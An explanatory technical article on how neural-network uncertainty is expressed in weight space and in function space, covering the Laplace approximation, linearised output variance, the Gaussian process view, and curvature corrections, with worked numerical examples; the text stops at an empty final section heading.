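# Weight-Space and Function-Space Uncertainty in Neural Networks

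## Uncertain weights and uncertain predictions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For an input x and a vector of weights θ, the network computes an output f(x, θ). Each fixed θ defines a function of x, so the network also maps weights to functions. Training searches for weights whose function fits a set of example inputs and targets. It usually produces one weight vector, and therefore one prediction for each new input.

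Many weight vectors usually fit the training data about equally well, and their functions can agree at the training inputs but differ elsewhere. The more they differ at a given input, the less trust the prediction there deserves. A digit-reading network returns a digit even for a picture of a letter, but a large spread among the plausible functions can flag such an unfamiliar input for a person to check. An experimenter can also use the spread to choose the next measurement.

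This uncertainty can be described as a spread over weights or as a spread over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, call these the weight-space view and the function-space view. Wilson (2026), in *Gaussian Processes*, a set of lecture slides, argues that weights in isolation are "completely divorced from the statistical properties of a model", because they matter only in combination with the form of the function. Wilson's example is a straight line, f(x) = w0 + w1·x, whose two weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the line's height at x is then 1 + x², so the same uncertainty in the weights gives a variance of 1 at x = 0 and 101 at x = 10.

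### From a prior to a Gaussian over the weights

Bayesian statistics makes "plausible weights" precise with a probability distribution. The starting point is a prior, which describes the weights before any data arrive. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α for each weight, where α is the prior precision. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed targets under a given set of weights, and rescales the product so that it sums to one:

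p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The result is the weight posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data D. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant, a measure of misfit to the data plus the penalty ½α‖θ‖², known as weight decay. Ordinary training minimises this sum to find the maximum a posteriori (MAP) weights θ*, the single most probable setting.

A peak has no width, and the exact width is out of reach for most networks, because the denominator p(D) is an integral over every possible weight vector. The Laplace approximation gets a width from the shape of the loss L at its minimum. It expands the loss to second order around θ*:

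L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The first-order term vanishes because the gradient is zero at a minimum. Exponentiating the negative of a quadratic gives a Gaussian, here with mean θ* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual weights, and the off-diagonal entries are the covariances between pairs of weights. The variance is larger in directions where the loss is flatter.

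In a real network, H can have directions of negative curvature, in which case its inverse is not a valid covariance. Practitioners therefore often replace the data part of H with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), which keeps the network's first derivatives and drops its second derivatives. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021), a survey with an accompanying software library, describes the GGN and the closely related Fisher matrix as the default choice in deep learning.

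The approximation dates from the eighteenth century. Its use for putting error bars on a network's output began around 1990 at AT&T Bell Laboratories, with a network that read digits. The network's ten outputs did not behave like probabilities, but a system reading whole strings of characters needed probabilities to compare candidates in context. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun first worked out the range of weights consistent with the training data, using a Gaussian whose widths came from the second derivatives of the loss. They then worked out how sensitive each output was to changes within that range, using derivatives from a slightly modified backpropagation algorithm. The variance of an output was a sum over the weights, with each term a squared derivative divided by a curvature. The sum took little computation because it ignored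 the covariances between weights. They used the resulting error bars as smoothing widths when they converted outputs into class probabilities.

MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, credited them for the output error bars and took the full inverse Hessian as the covariance of the weights. The same matrix gave MacKay a way to choose the strength of weight decay, and a count of how many weights the data really determine:

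γ = Σₐ λₐ / (λₐ + α)

Each λₐ is the curvature of the data misfit along one principal direction in weight space. A direction adds nearly 1 to the count if its curvature is strong and 0 if it has no curvature, in which case the Gaussian posterior is as wide as the prior along that direction. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) is the journal account of the framework and includes error bars on both weights and outputs.

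### Uncertainty about the function and noise in the data

A prediction can be uncertain because the data do not fully determine the function (epistemic uncertainty) or because the targets scatter around even the correct function (aleatoric uncertainty), for example due to measurement error. More data of the same kind reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

Denker and LeCun made much the same distinction in 1990, between having too little data and having poor-quality data. They pointed out that a network can be uncertain even when its training data contain no noise, if there are too few examples to determine the weights.

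In regression, where the target is a number, the two parts add. If the function has variance v at some input and the noise has variance σ², a new measurement there has variance v + σ². The distinction matters when comparing a predicted variance with measurements, because a large noise term can hide a poor estimate of v. From here on, "output variance" means v unless the text adds the noise.

### Equal functions from unequal weights

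The smallest network that shows the gap between weights and functions has two weights in a row:

f(x) = w1·w2·x

In the network f(x) = w₁w₂x, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give f(x) = x, although they are about 1.12 apart. Moving the same distance from (1, 1) to about (1.79, 1.79) raises the slope from 1 to 3.2. The distance between two weight settings therefore doesn't determine how much their predictions differ.

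The variance of the weights doesn't determine the variance of the output either. Suppose each weight varies independently with variance 0.01. The output variance is 0.0201·x² around (1, 1) and 0.0426·x² around (2, 0.5), more than twice as large, although both centres give the same function. The prior density also differs between the two settings. With α = 1, it is about three times as high at (1, 1) as at (2, 0.5), because (1, 1) is closer to zero.

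Conversely, a tiny weight change can have a large effect on the output. Moving w1 from 1 to 1.001, with w2 at 1, shifts the output by 0.001 at x = 1 and by 10 at x = 10,000. A seemingly negligible weight variance can therefore make the prediction very uncertain at a large input. If x is a length, merely switching its units from metres to millimetres multiplies the output shift from any given weight change by a thousand.

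### Three output variances

Converting a spread of weights into a spread of outputs requires the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs at x with respect to its weights. For the two-weight network, J(x) is the row (w2·x, w1·x).

Three quantities go by the name of a network's output variance, and each has a different source.

- **Linearised variance** is J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, the variance that follows from the weight covariance if the output changes in a straight line with the weights. Its randomness is that of the weight posterior. Its approximations are the Gaussian form of that posterior and the straight line, and it needs no random draws.
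- **Sampled variance** comes from drawing many weight vectors from the same weight posterior, running the real network with each and measuring the scatter of the outputs. The straight line is gone. The Gaussian remains, along with some error from the finite number of draws.
- **Retraining variance** is the scatter across networks trained separately, as in an ensemble. The randomness comes from new starting weights, new data samples or both. This variance involves neither a Gaussian nor a straight line, but a handful of networks estimates it only roughly, and nothing guarantees that a training run behaves like a draw from the posterior.

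The two-weight network is small enough to compute all three. Take a single observation, y = 1 at x = 1, with noise variance 0.01 and prior precision α = 1. The loss is

L = 50(w1·w2 − 1)² + ½(w1² + w2²)

It has two equally good minima, at (0.995, 0.995) and (−0.995, −0.995), and both give the slope 0.99. The Laplace approximation is centered on only one of them. At the positive minimum, the Hessian has diagonal entries of 100 and off-diagonal entries of 98. Its inverse gives each weight a variance of 0.2525 and the pair a covariance of −0.2475. Each weight's standard deviation is therefore about half its value, but the errors almost cancel in the product because if w1 is too high, w2 is very probably too low.

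| Output variance at x = 1 | What varies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised | Weights, under the Laplace posterior | 0.010 |
| Sampled, with many draws | Weights, under the same posterior | 0.135 |
| Retraining, new starts only | Starting weights | 0 |
| Retraining, new data | Noise in the observation | 0.010 |

The linearised and sampled values differ by a factor of more than thirteen, although both use the same Σ. The Gaussian stretches along a straight line on which one weight rises as the other falls, while the weights that fit the data lie along the curve w1·w2 ≈ 1. A step of one standard deviation along the line leads to about (1.495, 0.495), where the slope has dropped from 0.99 to 0.74. The linearised formula omits that drop. The exact posterior also gives a variance of about 0.010, so here linearisation corrects the error introduced by the Gaussian approximation. This is not guaranteed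 in a larger network, where linearisation can also miss variation that the exact posterior contains.

The two retraining values differ because the data are held fixed in one case and redrawn in the other. With fixed data, every run ends at one of the two minima, which compute the same function, so the variance is zero even though one noisy observation leaves the slope uncertain. If each run gets a fresh noisy observation, the fitted slope changes with it, and the variance matches that of the noise. Interpreting a retraining variance therefore requires knowing what changed between the runs.

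The choice between linearising and sampling affects larger networks as well. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, fitted a three-layer network with 50 hidden units to noisy samples of a sine wave and computed its predictions both ways. They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, which penalises wrong predictions and error bars that are too wide or too narrow, so lower is better. The linearised predictions scored 0.85 and the sampled ones 4.30, using the full weight covariance and a prior precision chosen by grid search on the Laplace estimate of p(D).

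## How linearisation turns weight covariance into output variance

The linearised variance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ comes from one approximation followed by one exact rule about Gaussians. The approximation expands the network in its weights around the MAP setting θ* and keeps only the first-order term:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

The right-hand side is the linearised network. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) points out that this network is linear in the weights but not in the inputs. Both f(x, θ*) and J(x) depend on x through every layer, so the linearised network can still be strongly nonlinear in x.

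The exact rule is that a linear map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian. Write δ for the deviation θ − θ*. Under the Laplace approximation δ has mean zero and covariance Σ, so the mean output is f(x, θ*), the prediction of the trained network. The output deviates from that mean by J(x)δ. For a given input J(x) is a constant, so it comes outside the expectation:

Var[J(x)δ] = E[J(x) δδᵀ J(x)ᵀ] = J(x) E[δδᵀ] J(x)ᵀ = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

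With several outputs, the linearised variance JΣJᵀ is a matrix with the variance of each output on its diagonal. With one output, it is a double sum over pairs of weights, ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ Jᵢ Σᵢⱼ Jⱼ. Denker and LeCun's 1990 formula kept only the terms with i = j. In the two-weight network f = w1·w2·x, at x = 1, those terms add up to 0.50. The covariance terms, with i ≠ j, contribute −0.49, so the linearised variance is 0.01.

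*Learning Surrogate LPV State-Space Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Olucha, Das and Tóth, 2026) adds the noise covariance Σₑ to the same formula, giving Σₑ + J Σ Jᵀ. Its models are simplified simulations of mechanical systems for use in controller design, and each has a small neural network as one component. The same two steps work there because they require only that the model be differentiable in its parameters.

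### The delta method

Statisticians call this calculation the delta method and use it to find the variance of a function of an estimate whose covariance is known. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) traces it to Lambert in 1765, Gauss in 1823 and Doob in 1935. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) names Tibshirani (1996) and Rivals and Personnaz (2000) as the closest earlier work on confidence intervals for nonlinear models such as small networks. In the usual version, Σ is the covariance of the estimate over repeated samples of data. *Hessian-Free Laplace in Bayesian Deep Learning* (McInerney and Kallus, 2024) calls the version for a weight posterior the Bayesian delta method, because its Σ also depends on the prior.

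*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (2019) describes the formula as a combination of sensitivity (the Jacobian) and parameter uncertainty (Σ). A very uncertain weight adds nothing to the variance at an input where the output's derivative with respect to it is zero, but can dominate the variance at another input.

Linearisation can also be applied to a quantity computed from the network's output. Schmitt and colleagues give the example of a model trained on one-year survival and used to predict ten-year survival, u = f¹⁰. By the chain rule, the gradient of u is 10f⁹ times the gradient of f. If the model predicts f = 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the ten-year prediction is 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Both calculations use the same weight covariance but different gradients.

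Schmitt and colleagues prove that the error of the linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1.5), where N is the number of training examples, if the posterior is Gaussian, its covariance shrinks as 1/N and the second derivatives stay bounded. The variance shrinks as 1/N, so the relative error approaches zero as N grows. They add that the conditions for such a posterior typically do not hold for neural networks. With limited data, the second-order terms of the expansion can matter a great deal, as they did in the two-weight network.

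### A weight covariance from first derivatives

The Laplace approximation uses the inverse Hessian of the loss as the weight covariance Σ. We can expand this Hessian with the chain rule. For one training example, let r be the derivative of log p(y | f) with respect to the output f, and let Λ be minus the second derivative. In regression with noise variance σ², r is (y − f)/σ² and Λ is 1/σ². In a two-class classifier with a single logit, r is the label minus the predicted probability p, and Λ is p(1 − p).

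Differentiating the log-likelihood once with respect to the weights gives Jᵀr. The second differentiation acts on both factors, because J and r both depend on the weights. Summed over the training examples, with the sign reversed and the prior added, the exact Hessian for a network with one output is

H = ∑ₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ − ∑ₙ rₙ ∇²fₙ + S₀⁻¹

Here Jₙ is the Jacobian at training input xₙ, ∇²fₙ is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output there, and S₀ is the prior covariance, usually the identity matrix divided by α. The middle term is expensive, and it can make H lose its positive curvature. The GGN approximation drops it:

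Σ⁻¹ = ∑ₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ + S₀⁻¹

Every term is now a product of first derivatives, with a weighting that is non-negative for the usual losses, so the sum has no negative curvature. Adding the prior term makes it invertible.

Omitting the middle term is exact if all residuals are zero or if the network is linear in its weights, which makes ∇²fₙ zero. Immer and colleagues regard zero residuals as unrealistic and undesirable, since a network with no residuals on noisy data has overfitted. A real network is not linear in its weights, but its linearised version is. The GGN is therefore the exact Hessian of the linearised network, and Immer and colleagues conclude that predictions should come from that model too.

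McInerney and Kallus give a weaker, statistical justification. If the residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with the second derivatives, the terms in the middle sum tend to cancel when there are many examples. That argument needs a lot of data, and the two-weight network has a single observation. Its residual is only 0.01, but dividing by the noise variance of 0.01 gives r = 1. Dropping the middle term changes the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian from 98 to 99, while the diagonal entries stay at 100:

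| Quantity | Exact Hessian | GGN |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 0.2525 | 0.5025 |
| Covariance of the two weights | −0.2475 | −0.4975 |
| Linearised output variance at x = 1 | 0.01000 | 0.00995 |

Changing two entries by about one per cent doubles the variance of each weight but changes the output variance at the training input by only half a per cent. Almost all the added weight variance lies in the direction where one weight rises as the other falls, and J(x) has almost no component in that direction.

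In larger networks, omitting the residual term can matter away from the data. McInerney and Kallus trained a network with 50 tanh units on noisy sine-wave data from two separate ranges of inputs, then computed 95% intervals with the exact Hessian and with the GGN. Both sets of intervals covered every test observation within the training ranges. Outside those ranges, the exact Hessian gave 92.5% coverage and a negative log-likelihood of 10.0, while the GGN gave 88.75% and 24.9. They infer that the residuals were not close enough to zero to ignore.

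### The same variance from a Gaussian process

The calculation so far derives uncertainty in the outputs from uncertainty in the weights. For a model that is linear in its weights, we can also calculate the output uncertainty without computing a posterior over the weights.

It starts from the prior. Gaussian weights with covariance S₀ make the linearised outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. The covariance between the outputs at two inputs, known as the kernel, is

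k(x, x′) = J(x) S₀ J(x′)ᵀ

When S₀ is the identity divided by α, the kernel is 1/α times the inner product of the two Jacobians. *Sparse Function-space Representation of Neural Networks* (Scannell, Mereu and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as the neural tangent kernel (NTK), here the empirical NTK at the trained weights. Two inputs have a large kernel value if the same weight changes move both outputs in the same direction.

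The ordinary rule for conditioning a Gaussian on noisy observations then gives the variance at a new input, written with a star:

K∗∗ − K∗N (K_NN + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ K_N∗

K∗∗ is the prior variance at the new input. K∗N holds the kernel values between the new input and the N training inputs, and K_NN holds those among the training inputs. Λ⁻¹ is a diagonal matrix with the noise variance of each training example. The formula subtracts from the prior variance the uncertainty that the training data remove at the new input. If the kernel between the new input and every training input is zero, the variance stays at its prior value.

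To see that this equals J Σ Jᵀ, stack the training Jacobians into one matrix J_N, so that Σ⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + J_NᵀΛJ_N and K_NN = J_N S₀ J_Nᵀ. The matrix inversion lemma, also called the Woodbury formula, states that

Σ = S₀ − S₀J_Nᵀ (K_NN + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ J_N S₀

Multiplying the right-hand side by Σ⁻¹ confirms the lemma. The first term becomes I + J_NᵀΛJ_N S₀, where I is the identity matrix. In the second term, Σ⁻¹S₀J_Nᵀ equals J_NᵀΛ(K_NN + Λ⁻¹), so the bracket cancels with its inverse and leaves J_NᵀΛJ_N S₀. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves I. Multiplying the lemma by J(x) on the left and J(x)ᵀ on the right turns S₀, S₀J_Nᵀ and J_N S₀ into K∗∗, K∗N and K_N∗, which gives the Gaussian process variance.

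For a linearised network with Gaussian noise, the weight-space and function-space descriptions give identical answers. In classification, the algebra is the same once Λ is evaluated at θ*, but the Gaussian posterior is itself an approximation. If the trained network's output serves as the mean, the equality also requires θ* to be the true minimum. Training often stops slightly short of it, so the best weights for the linearised model differ slightly from θ*. Immer and colleagues find those weights by optimising further. This problem is convex, so any minimum it has is global.

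### A straight line by both routes

Wilson's line f(x) = w0 + w1·x is linear in its weights, so linearisation changes nothing. Its Jacobian is J(x) = (1, x). Each weight keeps its prior variance of 1, and we add observations at x = −1 and x = 1 with noise variance 1.

In weight space, the two training Jacobians are (1, −1) and (1, 1). The sum of their products JₙᵀJₙ is twice the identity matrix, because the off-diagonal entries −1 and 1 cancel. Adding the prior precision gives three times the identity, so Σ is one third of the identity. Each weight has variance 1/3 and the two are uncorrelated. The output variance is

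J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ = (1 + x²)/3

In function space, the kernel is k(x, x′) = 1 + x·x′. Each training input has kernel value 2 with itself and 0 with the other, so K_NN + Λ⁻¹ is three times the identity. The kernel values between a new input x and the two training inputs are 1 − x and 1 + x. The variance is therefore

1 + x² − [(1 − x)² + (1 + x)²]/3 = 1 + x² − 2(1 + x²)/3 = (1 + x²)/3

At x = 3, the prior variance is 10, and the data reduce it by 6.67 to 3.33. A new measurement there would have a variance of 4.33, including noise. At the training inputs, the variance falls from 2 to 0.67.

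The observed targets do not appear in this calculation. In a straight-line model with known noise, the variance depends only on where the inputs lie. In a neural network, the targets also affect the variance because they determine θ* and therefore the Jacobian.

Because Σ is a multiple of the identity here, the variance is a third of the squared length of J(x). *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this form of Σ for large networks in general and uses the squared gradient norm as the uncertainty estimate, without computing Σ. The shortcut is exact for the line only because the two inputs are symmetric about zero.

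In the example, the Bayesian variance also differs from the variance over repeated datasets. Nodet and George derive the variance over repeated datasets for a linearised network with fixed training inputs and equal noise. With noise variance 1, their formula replaces Σ with Σ(J_NᵀJ_N)Σ. For the line this gives 2(1 + x²)/9, or 2.22 at x = 3, where the posterior variance is 3.33. The prior pulls the fitted weights towards zero, which makes the fit vary less between datasets but also biases it. The difference between the two variances, (1 + x²)/9, is the square of that bias, averaged over lines drawn from the prior.

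Nodet and George checked their formula on networks trained to fit sin(x)/x by retraining them 100 times with new noise on the same inputs. The linearised variance agreed well with the spread of the retrained networks' outputs when the noise was equally strong everywhere. When the noise varied, the linearised variance was too small where the noise was stronger than average. A second version of the formula, which replaces the single noise level with a separate error estimate for each training example, closely matched the results of retraining on entirely new datasets with varying noise.

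### Covariance between predictions

The same derivation gives more than a variance at each input. The deviations at inputs x and x′ are J(x)δ and J(x′)δ, with the same δ, so their covariance is

Cov[f(x), f(x′)] = J(x) Σ J(x′)ᵀ

For the line, the covariance between the predictions at x and x′ is (1 + x·x′)/3. The predictions at 3 and 4 have variances of 3.33 and 5.67 and a covariance of 4.33, so their correlation is 0.997. If the line is too high at 3, it is almost certainly too high at 4. The predictions at 3 and −3 have a correlation of −0.8, because an error in the slope raises one and lowers the other.

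A plot with an error bar at each input omits these relations, and they matter for any quantity that combines several predictions:

| Quantity | Variance from the joint covariance | Variance if the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| f(4) − f(3) | 0.33 | 9.00 |
| Average of f(3) and f(−3) | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| f(3) + f(4) | 17.67 | 9.00 |

The difference f(4) − f(3) is the slope w1, which has variance 1/3. Calculating this variance from the two error bars alone, assuming independence, gives a value 27 times too large. For the sum f(3) + f(4), the same calculation gives about half the true variance, so assuming independence is not reliably conservative.

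The variance of a quantity that combines several predictions can be computed without building their full covariance matrix. Schmitt and colleagues differentiate the combined quantity with respect to the weights. For a sum of predictions, this gradient is the sum of the Jacobians, and multiplying Σ by it on both sides gives the sum of every variance and covariance term. They applied this to a reduced version of GraphCast, a weather model in which a neural network predicts the next six hours and takes its own output as the next input. Their quantities included rainfall averaged over an area five days ahead and the cube of wind speed, which tracks the power of a wind turbine. Across 252 such quantities, tested on weather from 2018 to 2021, the linearised variances were of similar quality to those of popular alternatives, while requiring roughly the computation of one gradient. Ensembles scored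 best on average but required several complete forecasts. The scores compared predicted variances with actual forecast errors, which also include noise, so they do not test the epistemic variance alone. The experiment used a diagonal Σ, which accounts for covariance between predictions that comes from shared weights, but not from correlations between different weights.

### Cubic in weights or cubic in data

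The two routes give the same number but require very different amounts of computation. Weight space requires inverting a P × P matrix, where P is the number of weights, and this work grows as P³. Function space requires inverting an N × N matrix, which takes work that grows as N³, plus computing the inner products between Jacobians. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), a tutorial, gives the overall scaling as the smaller of the two cubes, since the inversion lemma allows inverting either matrix.

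For a network with a million weights and a thousand training examples, the weight covariance would fill four terabytes at four bytes per number, while the kernel matrix would fill four megabytes. *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks* (2021) therefore recommends function space as typically faster for neural networks, which tend to have more weights than training examples. Weight space has the advantage for models with few parameters. *Gaussian Processes and Limiting Linear Models* (2008) applies the same lemma in the opposite direction, so that the matrix to invert is the size of a small linear model rather than the size of the dataset.

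Large networks usually have large datasets too, which makes both exact methods infeasible. The usual remedy is to simplify Σ in weight space, or to use fewer training points in the kernel matrix in function space. Immer and colleagues used a random subset of M points and found that 50 or more improved on the plain MAP prediction, even when the full dataset was orders of magnitude larger. With the kernel and noise held fixed, leaving out data can only raise the variance, because each additional observation reduces it. Scannell and colleagues compress the information from all N examples into M representative inputs. On eight small classification tasks, with M at 20% of N, this performed about as well as the full Laplace approximation after tuning the prior precision.

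Olucha and colleagues also build Σ without inverting a large matrix. They start from the prior covariance and apply the matrix inversion lemma to one observation at a time, so each step inverts only a matrix the size of the output. For the straight line, the variance at x = 3 starts at 10, drops to 8.67 after the observation at −1, and reaches 3.33 after the observation at 1, which is nearer and removes four times as much variance. This method avoids numerical trouble in the inversion but still requires storing all P² entries of Σ.

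### A third route: nudge the prediction and refit

McInerney and Kallus's Hessian-free Laplace method obtains the linearised variance without computing either matrix. It takes the log posterior that training maximises, adds a small reward λf(x) for a higher prediction at the input of interest, x, and trains again from the existing weights. The less the data constrain the prediction at x, the more the reward changes it.

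When λ times the prediction at x is added to the log posterior, the gradient of the log posterior plus λJ(x)ᵀ is zero at the new optimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to λ, at λ = 0, gives −H(dθ/dλ) + J(x)ᵀ = 0, so the weights move at the rate H⁻¹J(x)ᵀ and the prediction moves at the rate J(x)H⁻¹J(x)ᵀ. In the limit of small λ, the change in the prediction divided by λ therefore equals the linearised variance.

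For the straight line at x = 3, the reward is λ(w0 + 3w1). It shifts w0 by λ/3 and w1 by λ, which raises the prediction by λ/3 + 3λ = 3.33λ. Dividing by λ gives 3.33 again. In the two-weight network, a small reward at x = 1 raises the prediction by 0.01λ. Dividing by λ gives 0.01, which matches the variance from the exact Hessian because the refit keeps the network's second derivatives. The GGN drops them and gives 0.00995.

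The method needs memory only for a second set of weights, but it requires a new fit for every input. To avoid this, McInerney and Kallus also propose a single fit that rewards the average prediction over many inputs. By the same derivation, the shift at x measures the average covariance between f(x) and the predictions at those inputs, which can differ greatly from the variance of f(x). If the inputs are 3 and −3, the straight line's reward depends only on w0, and the shift at x = 3 implies a variance of 0.33 instead of the correct 3.33.

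McInerney and Kallus used the shared fit in their experiments and acknowledge that it introduces error, which they describe as mild in practice so far. On the sine-wave data with a gap, its 95% intervals covered 92.5% of observations outside the training ranges, the same as with the exact Hessian. On a quadratic curve with a gap, they covered 87.5% of observations inside the training ranges, compared with 96.9% with the exact Hessian.

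## What the network's curvature adds or removes

Linearisation drops the terms that describe the network's curvature, which is how its derivatives change as the weights change. These terms matter when the weight posterior is wide enough for the derivatives to change appreciably within it. The sampled variance can then be far above or far below the linearised variance.

### The second-order term

Suppose the output at some input is exactly quadratic in the weights:

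f(θ* + δ) = f(θ*) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ

Here g is the gradient of the output, which equals J(x)ᵀ for a single output. H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, not the Hessian H of the loss. As before, δ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ.

The linear term averages to zero. The quadratic term generally doesn't, because the average of δᵢδⱼ is Σᵢⱼ. Its mean is

E[½ δᵀH_f δ] = ½ ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ (H_f)ᵢⱼ Σᵢⱼ = ½ tr(H_f Σ)

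where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average output of the sampled networks therefore differs from the output of the MAP network by this amount.

For the variance, multiply the linear term by the quadratic one. The product contains three factors of δ, and every such average is zero for a Gaussian centred on zero. The two terms are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add. To find the variance of the quadratic term, write δ as Σ^½z, where z is a vector of independent standard normal variables, and rotate z to the principal axes of Σ^½H_fΣ^½. The term becomes ½∑μᵢzᵢ², where the μᵢ are that matrix's eigenvalues. Each zᵢ² has variance 2, so the total is ½∑μᵢ², which equals ½ tr(H_fΣH_fΣ). The result is

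Var[f] = gᵀΣg + ½ tr(H_fΣH_fΣ)

The second term is a sum of squares, so in a purely quadratic network curvature can only add variance.

The two-weight network w1·w2·x is quadratic in its weights, so the formula is exact. At x = 1, H_f has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. With the covariance from the exact Hessian, the linear term is 0.010 and the quadratic term is 0.125, which add up to the sampled variance of 0.135. The mean shift is −0.25, so the average slope of the sampled networks is 0.74, compared with 0.99 for the MAP network.

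Linearisation can also miss the variance entirely. In *On Nonlinear Transformations of Gaussian Distributions*, Hendeby and Gustafsson give the example of the sum of the squares of two independent standard normal variables. The gradient is zero at the centre, so linearisation gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0. The true values are 2 and 4, and the second-order formulas reproduce both.

### Third derivatives can reduce the variance

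Real networks have derivatives of every order. The effect of the third is easiest to see with one weight, whose posterior has standard deviation s. Let a, b and c be the first three derivatives of the output at θ*:

f(θ* + δ) ≈ f(θ*) + aδ + ½bδ² + ⅙cδ³

The linear term has variance a²s² and the quadratic term b²s⁴/2. The cubic term correlates with the linear one, because a large δ makes both large. Twice their covariance is 2·a·(c/6)·E[δ⁴], and E[δ⁴] = 3s⁴ for a Gaussian, so this adds acs⁴. Leaving out terms in s⁶ and above,

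Var[f] ≈ a²s² + (b²/2 + ac)s⁴

The b² term can only raise the variance. The ac term lowers it if the slope a and the third derivative c have opposite signs, and the whole correction is negative if ac is below −b²/2. This happens where the output is steepest at θ* and flattens on both sides.

The same terms appear in the standard guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Bich (2025), in *Motivation for Amendment 1 to JCGM 100:2008*, notes that the guide corrected the variance for nonlinearity but corrected the mean only in some examples. A draft amendment, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds the missing mean shift. For independent inputs, this shift is half the sum of each input's variance times the second derivative with respect to that input.

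In one of the guide's examples, a height gauge may lean from the vertical by a small angle β, so the true height is the reading l times cos β. The slope is zero at β = 0, so linearisation gives no uncertainty. If β has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the second-order formulas lower the estimated height by 0.5% and give it a standard deviation of 0.7%.

### Products of weights and saturating outputs

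A deep network multiplies the weights of successive layers, and this kind of curvature adds variance. The simplest case is a chain of L weights, f = w1·w2·…·wL, with each weight independent, with mean 1 and variance s². The average of each squared weight is 1 + s², so the average of f² is (1 + s²)^L. The mean of f is 1, and the exact variance is

Var[f] = (1 + s²)^L − 1

Every derivative at the centre is 1, so the linearised variance is L·s². The second-order term is ½L(L − 1)s⁴, or 45s⁴ for ten weights:

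| Variance of each weight, L = 10 | Linearised | With second-order term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1045 | 0.1046 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 16.25 | 56.7 |

The second-order term corrects most of the error at s² = 0.1 but little of it at 0.5, where products of three or more deviations dominate. The error also grows with depth. If the linearised variance stays at 1 while L grows, the exact variance rises from 1 for a single weight to 1.25 for two and 1.59 for ten, and approaches 1.72. Training usually leaves weights correlated, which changes these numbers. *Variance of the Product of n Random Variables* (Kurdi and Nadarajah, 2025) gives identities that also cover dependent variables.

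Networks with piecewise-linear units are also nonlinear in their weights. As long as no unit switches from one linear piece to another, such a network is exactly linear in its input, but its output still depends on products of weights from different layers.

An output that saturates has the opposite effect. Take f = tanh(θ) with θ centred on zero. The output always lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is below 1 however large s is. The slope at zero is 1, so the linearised variance is s², which has no limit. The first three derivatives are 1, 0 and −2, so the corrected formula gives s² − 2s⁴:

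| Standard deviation of θ | Linearised | With s⁴ correction | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.394 |
| 3 | 9 | −153 | 0.745 |

The correction is accurate for a narrow posterior but gives an impossible negative variance for a wide one, so adding more terms to the expansion does not always improve the estimate. The sigmoid that turns a classifier's logit into a probability saturates in the same way.

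A pair of bounds avoids the expansion. *First order covariance inequalities via Stein's method* (2019) gives them for a function of a standard normal variable. Rescaled to a weight with variance s², they are

s² (E[f′])² ≤ Var[f] ≤ s² E[(f′)²]

where the averages run over the whole posterior. The linearised variance uses only the slope at the centre. If the average slope over the posterior is steeper than that, the linearised variance is too small. If the slope at the centre is the steepest anywhere, as for tanh around zero, the linearised variance is too large. At s = 1 the bounds place the variance of tanh(θ) between 0.37 and 0.46.

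The same overestimate can build up when a network takes its own output as its next input. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, trained a network with about 9,000 weights to advance the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables, by 0.01 time units per step. They made both the weights and the starting state uncertain. Nearby paths in this system separate rapidly, but all stay within a bounded region, which limits the true spread. The linearised calculation has no such limit, and its variance at first exceeded the spread of 3,000 simulated paths, then grew out of control after about 200 steps.

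Adams and Venturi kept the linearisation but applied it around 1,000 points, drawing new points every 20 steps. Each linear approximation therefore had to be accurate only over a short distance. The resulting mean and covariance closely matched those of the simulated paths over 500 steps. The method took about 20 minutes with 1,000 points and 2 minutes with 100 points, and worked about as well with 100.

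### Where more data closes the gap

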